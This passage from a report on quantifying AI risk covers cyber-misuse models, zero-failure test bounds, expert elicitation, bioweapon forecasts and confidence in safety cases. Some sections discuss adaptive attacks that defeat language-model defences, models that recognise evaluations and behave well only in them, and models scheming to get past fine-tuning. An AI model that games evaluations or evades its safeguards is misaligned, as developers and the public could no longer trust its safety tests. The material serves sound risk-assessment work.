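### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Nuclear and aerospace engineers call the combined use of these tools probabilistic risk assessment. They can divide a power system into generators, transformers and breakers, find or model the failure rate of each, and combine the rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that this method does not transfer directly to AI. A neural network has no comparable parts with known failure rates, and its behaviour can change with retraining or a new release. It may also fail in ways its designers did not foresee. The paper compares the task to modelling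 a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation".

In this adaptation, assessors first search for hazards using a taxonomy of what a system can do, what it knows and what it has access to. They then trace pathways from those features to harm in society, working forwards and backwards. Finally, they estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. A workbook combines the results into a report card. Test results and experience with comparable systems inform the estimates, but assessors still have to judge how that evidence bears on a harm that has never happened.

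Bands discourage people from claiming more precision than they have, but multiplying them along a long chain quickly produces a very wide range. If an assessor placed each of Larch's four numbers in a tenfold band, the highest possible product would be 10,000 times the lowest. It may therefore be better to assign one band to the whole pathway and use the separate steps to explain the choice.

Touzet and colleagues focus on how scenarios and estimates fit together. They argue that scores on tests of dangerous capabilities are inputs to a risk model, but that developers often treat them as the result. They also argue that a safety case does not replace a risk model, because it doesn't aim to map every scenario or estimate its likelihood. They think the risk model should supply evidence to the safety case.

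### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

The research organisation SaferAI has produced some of the most detailed estimates so far. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each type, they calculated the expected loss in dollars a year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success.

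They first estimated each risk assuming attackers got little or no benefit from AI. Their published example covers criminal groups of about ten people who break into small and medium-sized companies, steal and encrypt data, and demand a ransom. Some of the inputs are below.

| Input | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups making this type of attack | 10 | 1 to 40 | Industry data combined with assumed proportions |
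| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 | Estimated staff time and counts of known victims |
| Entry through a known software flaw | 60% | 25% to 90% | Judgement |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 20% to 90% | Judgement, informed by data on security tools |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25% to 90% | Judgement, informed by data on login security |
| Moving to other machines | 65% | 50% to 80% | Judgement, informed by data on backups |
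| Encrypting data and blocking recovery | 80% | 60% to 90% | Data on backup failures, plus judgement |

Even the count of ten groups combines data with assumptions. Murray and colleagues began with about 700 affiliates of ransomware services, extrapolated from the 193 that one large service had at its peak. They assumed that about 200 of the affiliates were ten-person groups and that 40% of these groups attacked companies of the right size. They then applied published figures for the share of attacks that involve both theft and encryption (40%) and the share that begin with a software flaw (29%).

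The attack has four more steps, each 85% or 90% likely to succeed. Multiplying the most likely values for all nine steps gives a success rate of about 6%. At that rate, ten groups each making 200 attempts a year would succeed about 130 times. If 30% of the victims paid, as the model assumes, the groups would collect about 40 ransoms.

The number of attempts was hard to estimate because criminals rarely publicise their failures. Murray and colleagues started from records suggesting three or four successes per person a year and assumed that about 10% of attempts succeed, which gave 350 attempts per group. The 6% success rate in their table would have given about 550, which is above the top of their range. They relied more on an estimate of staff time, which gave 150, and settled on 200. The estimated number of attempts can therefore depend on the assumed success rate, even though the two look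 like separate inputs.

To estimate the effect of AI, they used two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software vulnerabilities. The scores are measured, but their meaning for real attacks is entirely a matter of judgement, since no data connects the two. Nine cybersecurity specialists estimated the effect for the ransomware example. For the other eight attack types, the estimates came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model prompted to answer as five different experts.

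The best AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine models. It fell in the other two, which cover state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues give two reasons for the decreases. The simulated experts thought AI tools could hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which removed some of the high values that had pulled up the average. Part of the apparent fall in risk therefore came from how they expressed their uncertainty.

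Simulated experts and human specialists both estimated the ransomware example. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human specialists' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human specialists' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger, in places more than ten times as large. The other eight models rely on simulated experts, so they may understate the effect of AI.

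These models assume that attackers can use all of the AI system's abilities and that companies' defences stay the same, so they do not yet estimate residual risk. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the model's estimate by the chance that an attacker gets past the developer's safeguards. They left this factor out because determined attackers could still evade the safeguards on leading models. A developer can partly measure it by testing.

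### What tests without failures can show

Suppose Larch's developer runs $n$ tests of a safeguard and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 tests without a failure, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100. To claim a rate of at most 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one of those 30,000 tests fails, the upper bound rises to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the developer needs roughly 47,000 tests in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1 in 10,000.

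Splitting a pathway into steps can greatly reduce the number of tests needed, but multiplying the steps' failure rates assumes that the steps fail independently, which separate tests cannot establish. For example, a developer could test two safeguards 300 times each, claim a failure rate of 1 in 100 for both, and multiply to get 1 in 10,000. That takes 600 tests instead of 30,000.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) sets out the limits of this kind of evidence. Its main example is the standard for critical systems on passenger aircraft, which allows about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Testing one system for a billion hours would take more than 100,000 years, and running many copies at once would not shorten the test enough.

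They also asked what a tester should expect next after a run without failures. If the tester starts with no strong opinion, the chance that a system survives another $x$ hours after $t$ hours without failure is about

$$\frac{t}{t+x}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is about 50%, and the chance of a million more is about 1 in 1,000. A tester who still expects the system to run for a million hours must have believed something close to that before the test. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that other evidence, such as good development practices, experience with similar systems and backup programs written by separate teams, could help justify such a belief, but not enough to support claims of aircraft-level reliability.

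Larch's developer faces the same problem with its main figure, a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. Supporting that figure by observation alone would take about 30,000 years of use without a catastrophe. Tests can measure how often the safeguards fail, but they provide little evidence about how many people will attempt an attack or how much harm would follow.

### Why AI tests may not match real use

The $3/n$ rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the situations the safeguard will face. If Larch's developer generates 30,000 prompts by rewording 100 basic attacks, and each attack either works in every wording or in none, the developer has effectively run 100 tests, and the upper bound is 3% rather than 1 in 10,000.

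Attackers also learn from their failures. Touzet and colleagues describe a phishing detector that blocks an attacker's first 100 attempts. The attacker uses those failures to design attempt 101, so treating the attempts as independent would underestimate the chance of an eventual breach. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences for language models. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. A test with a fixed list of prompts can therefore produce a very low failure rate for a safeguard that a persistent attacker would usually beat.

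The way a system is deployed also changes. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what a frontier system can do depends on its prompts, the tools connected to it and the other systems it interacts with. If Larch's developer tests a chat model and later connects it to a laboratory's ordering system, the earlier tests will not have covered that use. The same doubt arises with each retrained version, and the developer must either repeat the tests or argue that the old results still apply.

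Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A model that recognises a test may still behave as it normally would. But if Larch recognised 90% of its 30,000 tests and always behaved well in those, only the other 3,000 would be informative, and the upper bound would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

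### Useful estimates or false precision

Murray and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses and advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They publish them anyway because specific estimates show where people disagree. Two specialists who both call a risk "moderate" may have quite different reasons, but if one thinks 60% of break-ins succeed and the other thinks 20% do, they can compare evidence. Touzet and colleagues add that estimates show which step most needs a safeguard and let analysts check a model against later incidents. They also warn of quantitative bias, the tendency to give numbers too much weight, especially when they look precise.

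A residual-risk score reported to seven digits can look much more precise than it is. In *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026) calculated a score of 2,563,283 for a warehouse robot by multiplying factors such as the frequency and severity of a threat, then dividing by the effectiveness of the controls. They explain that the score does not correspond to money or physical damage and is useful only for comparisons.

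A more basic objection is that splitting a risk into steps may not make it easier to estimate. It helps reactor engineers because they know far more about how often pumps fail than about how often reactors melt down. But a cybersecurity specialist may know no more about the chance of "running malicious code" at a typical company than about the total yearly damage. Asking for the total directly might then be just as accurate, with fewer opportunities for error. The steps would still be useful as an explanation that others could check.

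Both sides can find support in the history of nuclear power. Until the mid-1960s, American regulators argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. When experts realised that a melted core could breach those barriers, regulators had to argue instead that such accidents were unlikely enough. In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400. A team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen had used event trees and fault trees to estimate the risk. The study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and its executive summary compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with that from meteorites.

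Critics attacked the study's data, its treatment of linked failures and its reassuring summary. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported that the method was sound and that regulators should use it more widely. The group could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but believed the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable.

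Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misread the situation. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but the study had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. American power reactors had run for fewer than 1,000 reactor-years by then. If the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year was right, the chance of a core melt in that time was below 5%. One accident is too little evidence to show whether the estimate was too low, but it did not support the precision claimed for it. The study's account of how accidents happen had proved more useful than its overall estimate, and the NRC later made probabilistic risk assessment a regular part of regulation.

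Murray and colleagues likewise consider their cyber models more suitable for ranking risks than for measuring them. A safety case that compares Larch's residual risk with a fixed limit needs an estimate of the total risk, the kind of figure the NRC declined to rely on in 1979. Reactor analysts had decades to improve their estimates, but Larch's developer may replace the model within a year.

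## Asking experts for probabilities

Most of the inputs to SaferAI's cyber models relied on judgement, and Larch's developer would also need judgement to estimate how likely anyone is to attempt a pathogen attack. Expert elicitation is a set procedure for obtaining probabilities from people with relevant knowledge. It can reduce some errors, such as overconfidence and deference to senior colleagues, but it cannot supply knowledge that nobody has.

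### From a question to a set of estimates

If the developer wants a yearly probability for Larch's pathogen hazard, it must ask experts a question that specifies the outcome, the period and the conditions. Two experts who agree about everything that matters could still give different answers to "Will Larch help terrorists?" The developer could instead ask for the probability that, within 12 months of Larch's release with its present safeguards, somebody uses it to cause an outbreak that kills at least 1,000 people and would not have happened without Larch. The developer must also say whether laboratory accidents count.

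It then chooses a panel. For biological risks, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends a mix of biosecurity specialists who can interpret test scores, weapons experts who can judge whether a scenario is realistic, and biodefence practitioners who know how well each barrier works. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that few people understand both a dangerous field and AI. Skilled general forecasters could fill some places, but the workshop left open whether they can judge highly technical questions.

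Before the real questions, the experts practise on quantities with known answers. They give ranges that they are 90% sure contain the true answer, and a facilitator shows them how often the ranges did. Untrained people's ranges usually miss far more than one answer in ten.

Each expert then answers the real questions alone, because people in a group tend to shift their estimates towards the first number they hear. In a common format, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and finally their confidence that the truth lies within the range. Suppose one expert's best guess is 4 in 10,000, and she is 60% confident that the truth lies between 2 and 8 in 10,000. To compare this with other experts' 90% ranges, the analyst can multiply the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by 90/60, which gives a range of 1 to 10 in 10,000.

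Next, the experts compare answers and discuss their reasons. One of them may know of a difficult laboratory step that the others overlooked. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the analyst combines these.

### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's classical model

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. A facilitator collects anonymous answers from experts, circulates a summary of them with the experts' reasons, and repeats this until the answers settle. The experts usually don't meet. Anonymity protects junior experts from pressure by senior ones, but people may still move towards the group's answer merely because it is the group's.

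In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a modified Delphi method, experts give estimates, hold a discussion, and then estimate again. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and let the experts share evidence, and they do not have to agree. SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses this protocol for its human panels.

Both methods usually give every expert the same weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke designed his classical model to give more weight to experts who do well on test questions. Each expert states a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for quantities whose true values the analyst knows. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert should see 5% of the true values fall below the range, 45% in its lower part, 45% in its upper part and 5% above it. If $s_i$ is the share that actually falls in each of the four intervals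 and $p_i$ is the expected share, the analyst calculates

$$2N \sum_i s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

for $N$ questions and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The resulting score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck.

Suppose Ana and Ben each answer ten test questions. Five of the true values fall in the lower part of Ana's ranges, four in the upper part and one above her range. Only four fall within Ben's ranges, with three below and three above. Ana scores 0.68 and Ben 0.002. The model then multiplies each score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, so that nobody can get a high weight by giving very wide ranges. Ben's ranges are narrower, which helps him, but this is very unlikely to make up for a score more than 300 times lower than Ana's. The analyst may also set a minimum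 score, below which an expert gets no weight.

The weights are useful only if experts who do well on the test questions also do well on the real one. A reactor study can test engineers on valves and pumps much like the ones it covers. Larch's developer could ask experts about past laboratory accidents or the results of AI tests, but nobody knows how well their answers would predict their skill at estimating the probability of an unprecedented attack.

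### Combining five answers

Suppose five experts estimate the yearly risk from Larch's pathogen hazard at 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The analyst could take the median (the middle answer), the geometric mean (the fifth root of the product) or the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average). The table shows each result in chances per 10,000 and how it changes when one expert's answer changes.

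| Rule | Original answers | Highest answer becomes 1 in 2 | Lowest answer becomes 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 2.5 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Arithmetic mean | 22 | 1,002 | 22 |

The median protects the result from one careless or dishonest answer, but it also discards a warning from one expert who knows something the others do not. The arithmetic mean preserves the warning. In the original answers, the most worried expert accounts for 89% of the mean, so the developer should examine that person's reasons with particular care. The geometric mean gives equal influence to an answer ten times higher and an answer ten times lower, but a single answer of zero makes the whole result zero.

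The choice between the two means depends on why the experts disagree. If they hold rival theories, and each theory has an equal chance of being right, the overall chance of harm is the arithmetic mean, for the same reason that we could combine the chances of harm under a true claim and a false one. But if the experts share a theory and each estimate is off by a random factor, too high as often as too low, the arithmetic mean tends to exaggerate the risk and the geometric mean will be closer.

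Another advantage of the arithmetic mean is that it gives the same total across hazards whether the analyst averages first or adds first. Suppose three experts estimate two hazards that cannot both cause a catastrophe in the same year. In chances per 10,000, they give 1, 1 and 10 for the first hazard and 10, 1 and 1 for the second. The arithmetic mean gives a total of 8 either way. Each hazard has a median of 1, so the medians add up to 2, but the experts' totals are 11, 2 and 11, with a median of 11. A developer that adds the medians in its risk register can therefore report a total far below what most of its experts believe.

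The developer should choose the rule before it sees any answers. If it accepts hazards below 2 in 10,000 a year, Larch's pathogen hazard passes under the median, narrowly fails under the geometric mean and fails by a factor of 11 under the arithmetic mean. A developer that chose afterwards could pick the result it wanted, and even an honest one might find the most convenient rule the most persuasive. Publishing all five answers would let readers apply another rule.

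### Turning a benchmark score into a probability

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes SaferAI's trial of the IDEA protocol on a narrow question. In the scenario, a criminal group has gained access to a large American company's systems and wants to create and install malware there. Professional forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. The experts estimated how far that chance would rise if the group could use a language model, given the hardest Cybench puzzle the model could reliably solve.

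SaferAI invited 20 specialists to consider five puzzles, which had taken the fastest human teams between seven minutes and five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read and make an estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise it. Seven answered every question. Murray and colleagues excluded two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The remaining experts thought the models of the time would raise the chance of success to 30–35%, and a model that could solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65%.

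The experts worked in two groups. After discussing a four-hour puzzle, the members of each group gave closer estimates, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 percentage points to 25. The average of the three experts in Group A rose from 52% to 58%, while that of the two in Group B fell from 34% to 33%. If SaferAI had run only one group, the agreement within it would have looked like evidence that the answer was right.

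Group A thought many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from a model that could solve hacking puzzles. Group B thought real malware development involves many connected problems that isolated puzzles do not test. A trial that measured how much AI helps people with realistic attacks might settle this disagreement, but more hacking puzzles would not. Murray and colleagues recommend evaluations like this trial.

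The wording also caused trouble. Participants asked how well defended the company was, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve a puzzle just once or every time. Some also felt inclined to raise their estimates with each puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. A later study could remove that influence by shuffling the puzzles.

### Forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic

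Cybersecurity experts can consult decades of incident records, but there have been almost no sophisticated modern biological attacks, so biosecurity experts have to reason about events that have never happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments.

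The institute asked for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%. The participants also made forecasts under particular assumptions about AI and safeguards:

- If AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the median rose to 1.5%.
- If AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, it rose to 1.25%.
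- If AI had that second ability but two sets of safeguards were in place, it fell to 0.4%.

Under the first set of safeguards, AI developers would keep their models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past refusals. The second would legally require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar materials to screen customers and orders. Together, the safeguards removed nearly 90% of the apparent increase in risk. Larch's developer could not claim all of that reduction in a safety case, because it can protect its own model but cannot make DNA companies screen orders. The 0.4% also covers the whole world's risk, most of which would exist without Larch.

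Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists on that test until after 2030, but the institute, working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

A second study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, found an error in the other direction. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of a randomised trial run by the nonprofit Active Site. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use language models from mid-2025.

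| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all participants | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Novices who completed all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists know the most about the laboratory work, but their forecasts were the furthest from the result. There were only 17 of them, so the gap may partly reflect chance. The experts underestimated AI on a written test and overestimated it in a laboratory, so a developer could not have corrected the forecasts in both studies by raising or lowering every estimate.

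The trial also gave researchers a rare chance to test whether more accurate forecasters see less danger. Parry and colleagues scored participants on 12 questions about the trial and looked separately at the 15 most accurate. The median probability these 15 gave for a severe human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all participants. Relying on the most accurate forecasters resembles using Cooke's weights, and it lowered the estimate by less than a factor of two. Participants differed from one another by much more, with a quarter giving 0.005% or less and another quarter giving 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

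### Asking how one event changes another

The institute's questions about capabilities and safeguards asked for conditional probabilities. An analyst can use such questions to find out whether experts think two events are linked. Suppose an expert thinks each of Larch's two safeguards, on its own, fails against 10% of attackers. The analyst asks what share of the attackers who beat refusal training would also evade monitoring. If the expert says 40%, 4% of attackers would beat both, instead of the 1% expected if the safeguards failed independently.

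A third question checks whether the answers are consistent. With $A$ for a failure of refusal training and $B$ for a failure of monitoring,

$$P(B) = P(B \mid A)\,P(A) + P(B \mid \text{not } A)\,(1 - P(A)).$$

Monitoring must therefore miss about 7% of the attackers whom refusal training would have stopped. If the expert instead says 10%, the overall miss rate comes to 13%, so the expert needs to reconsider at least one answer. People often find such conditional probabilities easier to give than a correlation.

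The number of questions grows quickly. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five uncertain quantities has ten pairs to consider, and a model with ten quantities has 45. An analyst would have to concentrate on the pairs that could change the total most.

Conditional answers also may not predict what people will believe once the condition is met. The institute's earlier results suggested that forecasts might be near 1.5% after AI had matched the virologists. But when Parry and colleagues ran their later survey, after AI had done so, the median was again 0.3% before participants learned the trial's result. This is only weak evidence, because the two surveys used different panels and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, but it is a reason to repeat an elicitation after a major change instead of relying on an old conditional answer.

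### Language models in place of experts

Simulated experts like SaferAI's are appealing partly because human panels are slow and expensive. Barrett and colleagues ran a Delphi process with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave them roles such as economist or policy analyst. In each round, every copy estimated a probability and then received a summary of the others' answers. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was an average weighted towards the copies whose answers had changed least between rounds.

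They tested the method on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that opened after the model's training data ended and had since been resolved. The simulated panel gave less extreme probabilities than the site's human forecasters and had a better calibration score. The comparison was unfair to the model in one respect, because the human forecasters could use months of later news in their final forecasts.

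Calibration alone does not make a forecast informative. If 40 of 100 events happened, a forecaster who said 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing any event from another. Asking a panel 100 ordinary yes-or-no questions also cannot show whether it can tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000.

Barrett and colleagues then applied the method to eight defeaters, or specific reasons to doubt a claim, in the cyber safety case template. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, including 69% for the possibility that serious attacks might stay undisclosed. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme to get past fine-tuning. Over ten runs, the standard deviation for each defeater was between 4 and 7 percentage points. The estimates were therefore repeatable, but they could still be consistently wrong.

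Fifty copies of one model share the same training, so they are likely to share its errors. When the errors of $n$ experts have an average correlation of $\rho$ and similar size, averaging their answers is only as good as averaging

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.9, 50 copies are worth about 1.1 independent experts. Human panels suffer from this too. If five specialists have read the same few reports and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they are worth fewer than two.

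Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues worried about the lack of validation for simulated experts but wanted to test them further because suitable human experts are scarce. The gap between SaferAI's simulated and human experts is a reason for caution.

### A survey of sixteen employees

In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic relied partly on its own staff to assess whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. Some of its other evidence was no longer reassuring. The model scored 0.613 on one internal set of AI research tasks, just above 0.6, the score at which the test could no longer rule out that a model had the ability of an entry-level researcher. On most tasks in another set, it scored at or near the maximum.

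The company therefore asked 16 members of its technical staff whether the model was more than 50% likely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of improvements to the surrounding tools. According to the report, none thought so. They said the model could not manage ambiguous week-long tasks by itself and lacked the context to set priorities. They estimated that it increased their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research "very low" because of the model's limited abilities.

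METR, which also reviewed this chapter, argued that the survey provided little evidence for that rating, although it accepted the rating on other grounds. It objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if 15 randomly chosen employees had all said no, up to 18% of all staff could have disagreed, at 95% confidence.

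The coarse options are a more serious problem. Sixteen people who each thought there was a 49% chance would have produced the same unanimous "no" as sixteen who thought there was no chance. If Anthropic had asked each person for a probability and a range, readers could have told these cases apart. METR also noted that AI could be dangerous if it substantially sped up AI research before fully automating it, which the question about replacing a researcher would not capture.

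People may also misjudge how much AI helps them. METR cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to similar surveys. In a trial it published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer.

Employees also have a stake in the answer. They may own shares in the company, or know that a "yes" could bring costly restrictions on a model they have worked on for months. Enthusiasm for their own product could equally lead them to overrate it. Anonymous answers, outside panel members and a survey run by somebody outside the product team would reduce these pressures.

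Forecasting tournaments use scoring rules under which people expect to do best by stating what they believe. One such rule charges a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. This rule gives experts almost no incentive to be honest about rare catastrophes. If an expert believed the risk was 1 in 1,000 but reported 1 in 10,000, the expected penalty would rise by less than 0.000001. Even if a penalty of 1 meant losing $1 million, the misstatement would cost the expert an average of 81 cents.

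## Carrying doubt up to the main claim

Expert elicitation can give a confidence figure for each narrow claim in a safety case, such as the claim that monitoring stops 90% of attackers. The decision to release Larch depends on the main claim. Because the main claim rests on many narrow ones, small doubts about each can add up to a large doubt about it.

### The product and the sum of doubts

Suppose Larch's main claim follows from three narrower claims, all of which must be true: refusal training works as stated, monitoring works as stated, and dangerous attempts are as rare as the developer thinks. The developer is 95% confident in the claim about refusal training and 90% confident in each of the others.

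If the claims are independent, the chance that all three are true is the product of the confidences:

$$0.95 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 0.77.$$

This product rule is the chain rule for pathways, with plain probabilities in place of conditional ones because the claims are independent.

The sum-of-doubts rule does not need independence. Doubt is one minus confidence, so the three doubts are 5%, 10% and 10%. The argument fails if at least one claim is false, and by Boole's inequality the chance of that is at most the sum of the doubts, 25%. The developer can therefore be at least 75% confident that all three claims are true. For any number of claims with confidences $c_i$,

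$$\text{confidence} \ge 1 - \sum_i (1 - c_i).$$

If the doubts add up to more than 100%, the lower bound is zero and is of no use to the developer. The sum is exact only if no two claims can be false together. Barrett and colleagues write that it is exact when the doubts are independent, but independent doubts in this example combine to 23%, not 25%. At the other extreme, if a single flaw were behind all three doubts, confidence that every claim is true would be 90%, the same as for the weakest claim.

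The main claim can also be true when part of the argument for it is false. Larch's monitoring might work well even though the developer tested it badly. Both rules therefore tend to understate confidence in the main claim.

### Seven components of a cyber safety case

Both rules come from Assurance 2.0, a method for building and assessing safety cases, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*. Barrett and colleagues applied the rules to a small part of the cyber template, the claim about novel attacks. For that claim, they supplied a hypothetical version of the argument that Feakins and colleagues found missing.

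One fragment of that argument is meant to show that the developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. Three narrower claims support this: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within another five, and they shut the system down within one more. Each of the three depends on evidence and on a side-claim, a condition that must hold for the evidence to count. For example, a successful shutdown drill is good evidence only if the drill resembled a real emergency. A further side-claim, that staff carry out the three activities in sequence without delay, brings the number of components to seven.

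With illustrative confidences of 60%, 90% and 80% in what the evidence shows, and some doubt about the side-claims, the product rule gave about 20% for the whole fragment. The sum of doubts gave zero. Barrett and colleagues then calculated the confidence $p$ that each of seven equal components would need for an overall confidence of 95%. By the sum of doubts,

$$7p - 6 = 0.95, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 0.99286,$$

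and by the product rule,

$$p^7 = 0.95, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 0.99270.$$

Both round to 99.3%. The rules nearly agree because two such small doubts are very unlikely to come true together.

A full safety case has many more components. With $n$ equal components, the doubt in each can be at most about 5% divided by $n$.

| Components | Confidence needed in each for 95% overall | Overall confidence if each is at 99.3%, sum of doubts | Overall confidence if each is at 99.3%, product |
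|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.3% | 95% | 95% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 86% | 87% |
| 100 | 99.95% | 30% | 50% |

Somebody who is right 99.3% of the time makes about one mistake in 140 judgements. Few experts have a record on questions about frontier AI that could show this accuracy. The results from Barrett and colleagues' simulated panel varied by several percentage points from run to run, which is too much to distinguish 99.3% from 95%.

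Both rules also penalise thoroughness. If Larch's developer writes down a previously unstated assumption, the calculated confidence falls, even though the argument is now easier to check. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors raise the figure by hand to compensate. Barrett and colleagues warn that such adjustments are subjective and make different assessments hard to compare.

### Choosing a rule to fit the argument

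Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they choose the calculation according to how the narrower claims support the claim above them. They illustrate the choice with three claims held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

| How the claims support the one above | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and nobody knows how the doubts are linked | Sum of doubts | At least 55% |
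| All must hold, and they are independent | Product | 61% |
| Each builds on the ones before | Product of conditional confidences (90%, 89%, 95%) | 76% |
| Each covers a separate set of circumstances | Average, weighted 50%, 30% and 20% | 86.5% |
| Each supports the whole claim, but the arguments overlap completely | Highest confidence | 90% |
| Each supports the whole claim by independent means | Product of doubts, subtracted from one | 99.7% |

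The same three figures can therefore support anything from 55% to 99.7%, so the choice of rule can matter more than the figures. In the cyber fragment, each step assumes that the previous one succeeded. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the product of the confidences is exact there if assessors state each confidence on that assumption.

They recommend the weighted average for arguments divided by hazard, which is how Larch's case is divided. The average is correct if exactly one of several situations will arise, such as one of three operating conditions, and the developer has a confidence level for each. But Larch's release is safe only if the developer has dealt with all three hazards (pathogen, power-grid and security). If it is 90%, 85% and 80% confident that it has dealt with each of them, it cannot be more than 80% confident that it has dealt with all three, yet the weighted average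 would give 86.5%.

### Two arguments for one claim

Two separate arguments for a claim can justify more confidence in it than either does alone. Suppose a developer claims that a program contains no leftover code that could run by accident. Testing alone justifies 95% confidence, and automated code analysis alone justifies 90%. If the two would fail independently, the chance that both are wrong is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%, which leaves 99.5% confidence.

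Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply by their confidence that the two arguments really are different enough. At 90%, the result is 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. That can't be right, since adding a favourable analysis should not by itself make the tests less convincing. It is better to give the other 10% its own value. If the analysis adds nothing in that case, the developer still has the tests, and its overall confidence is

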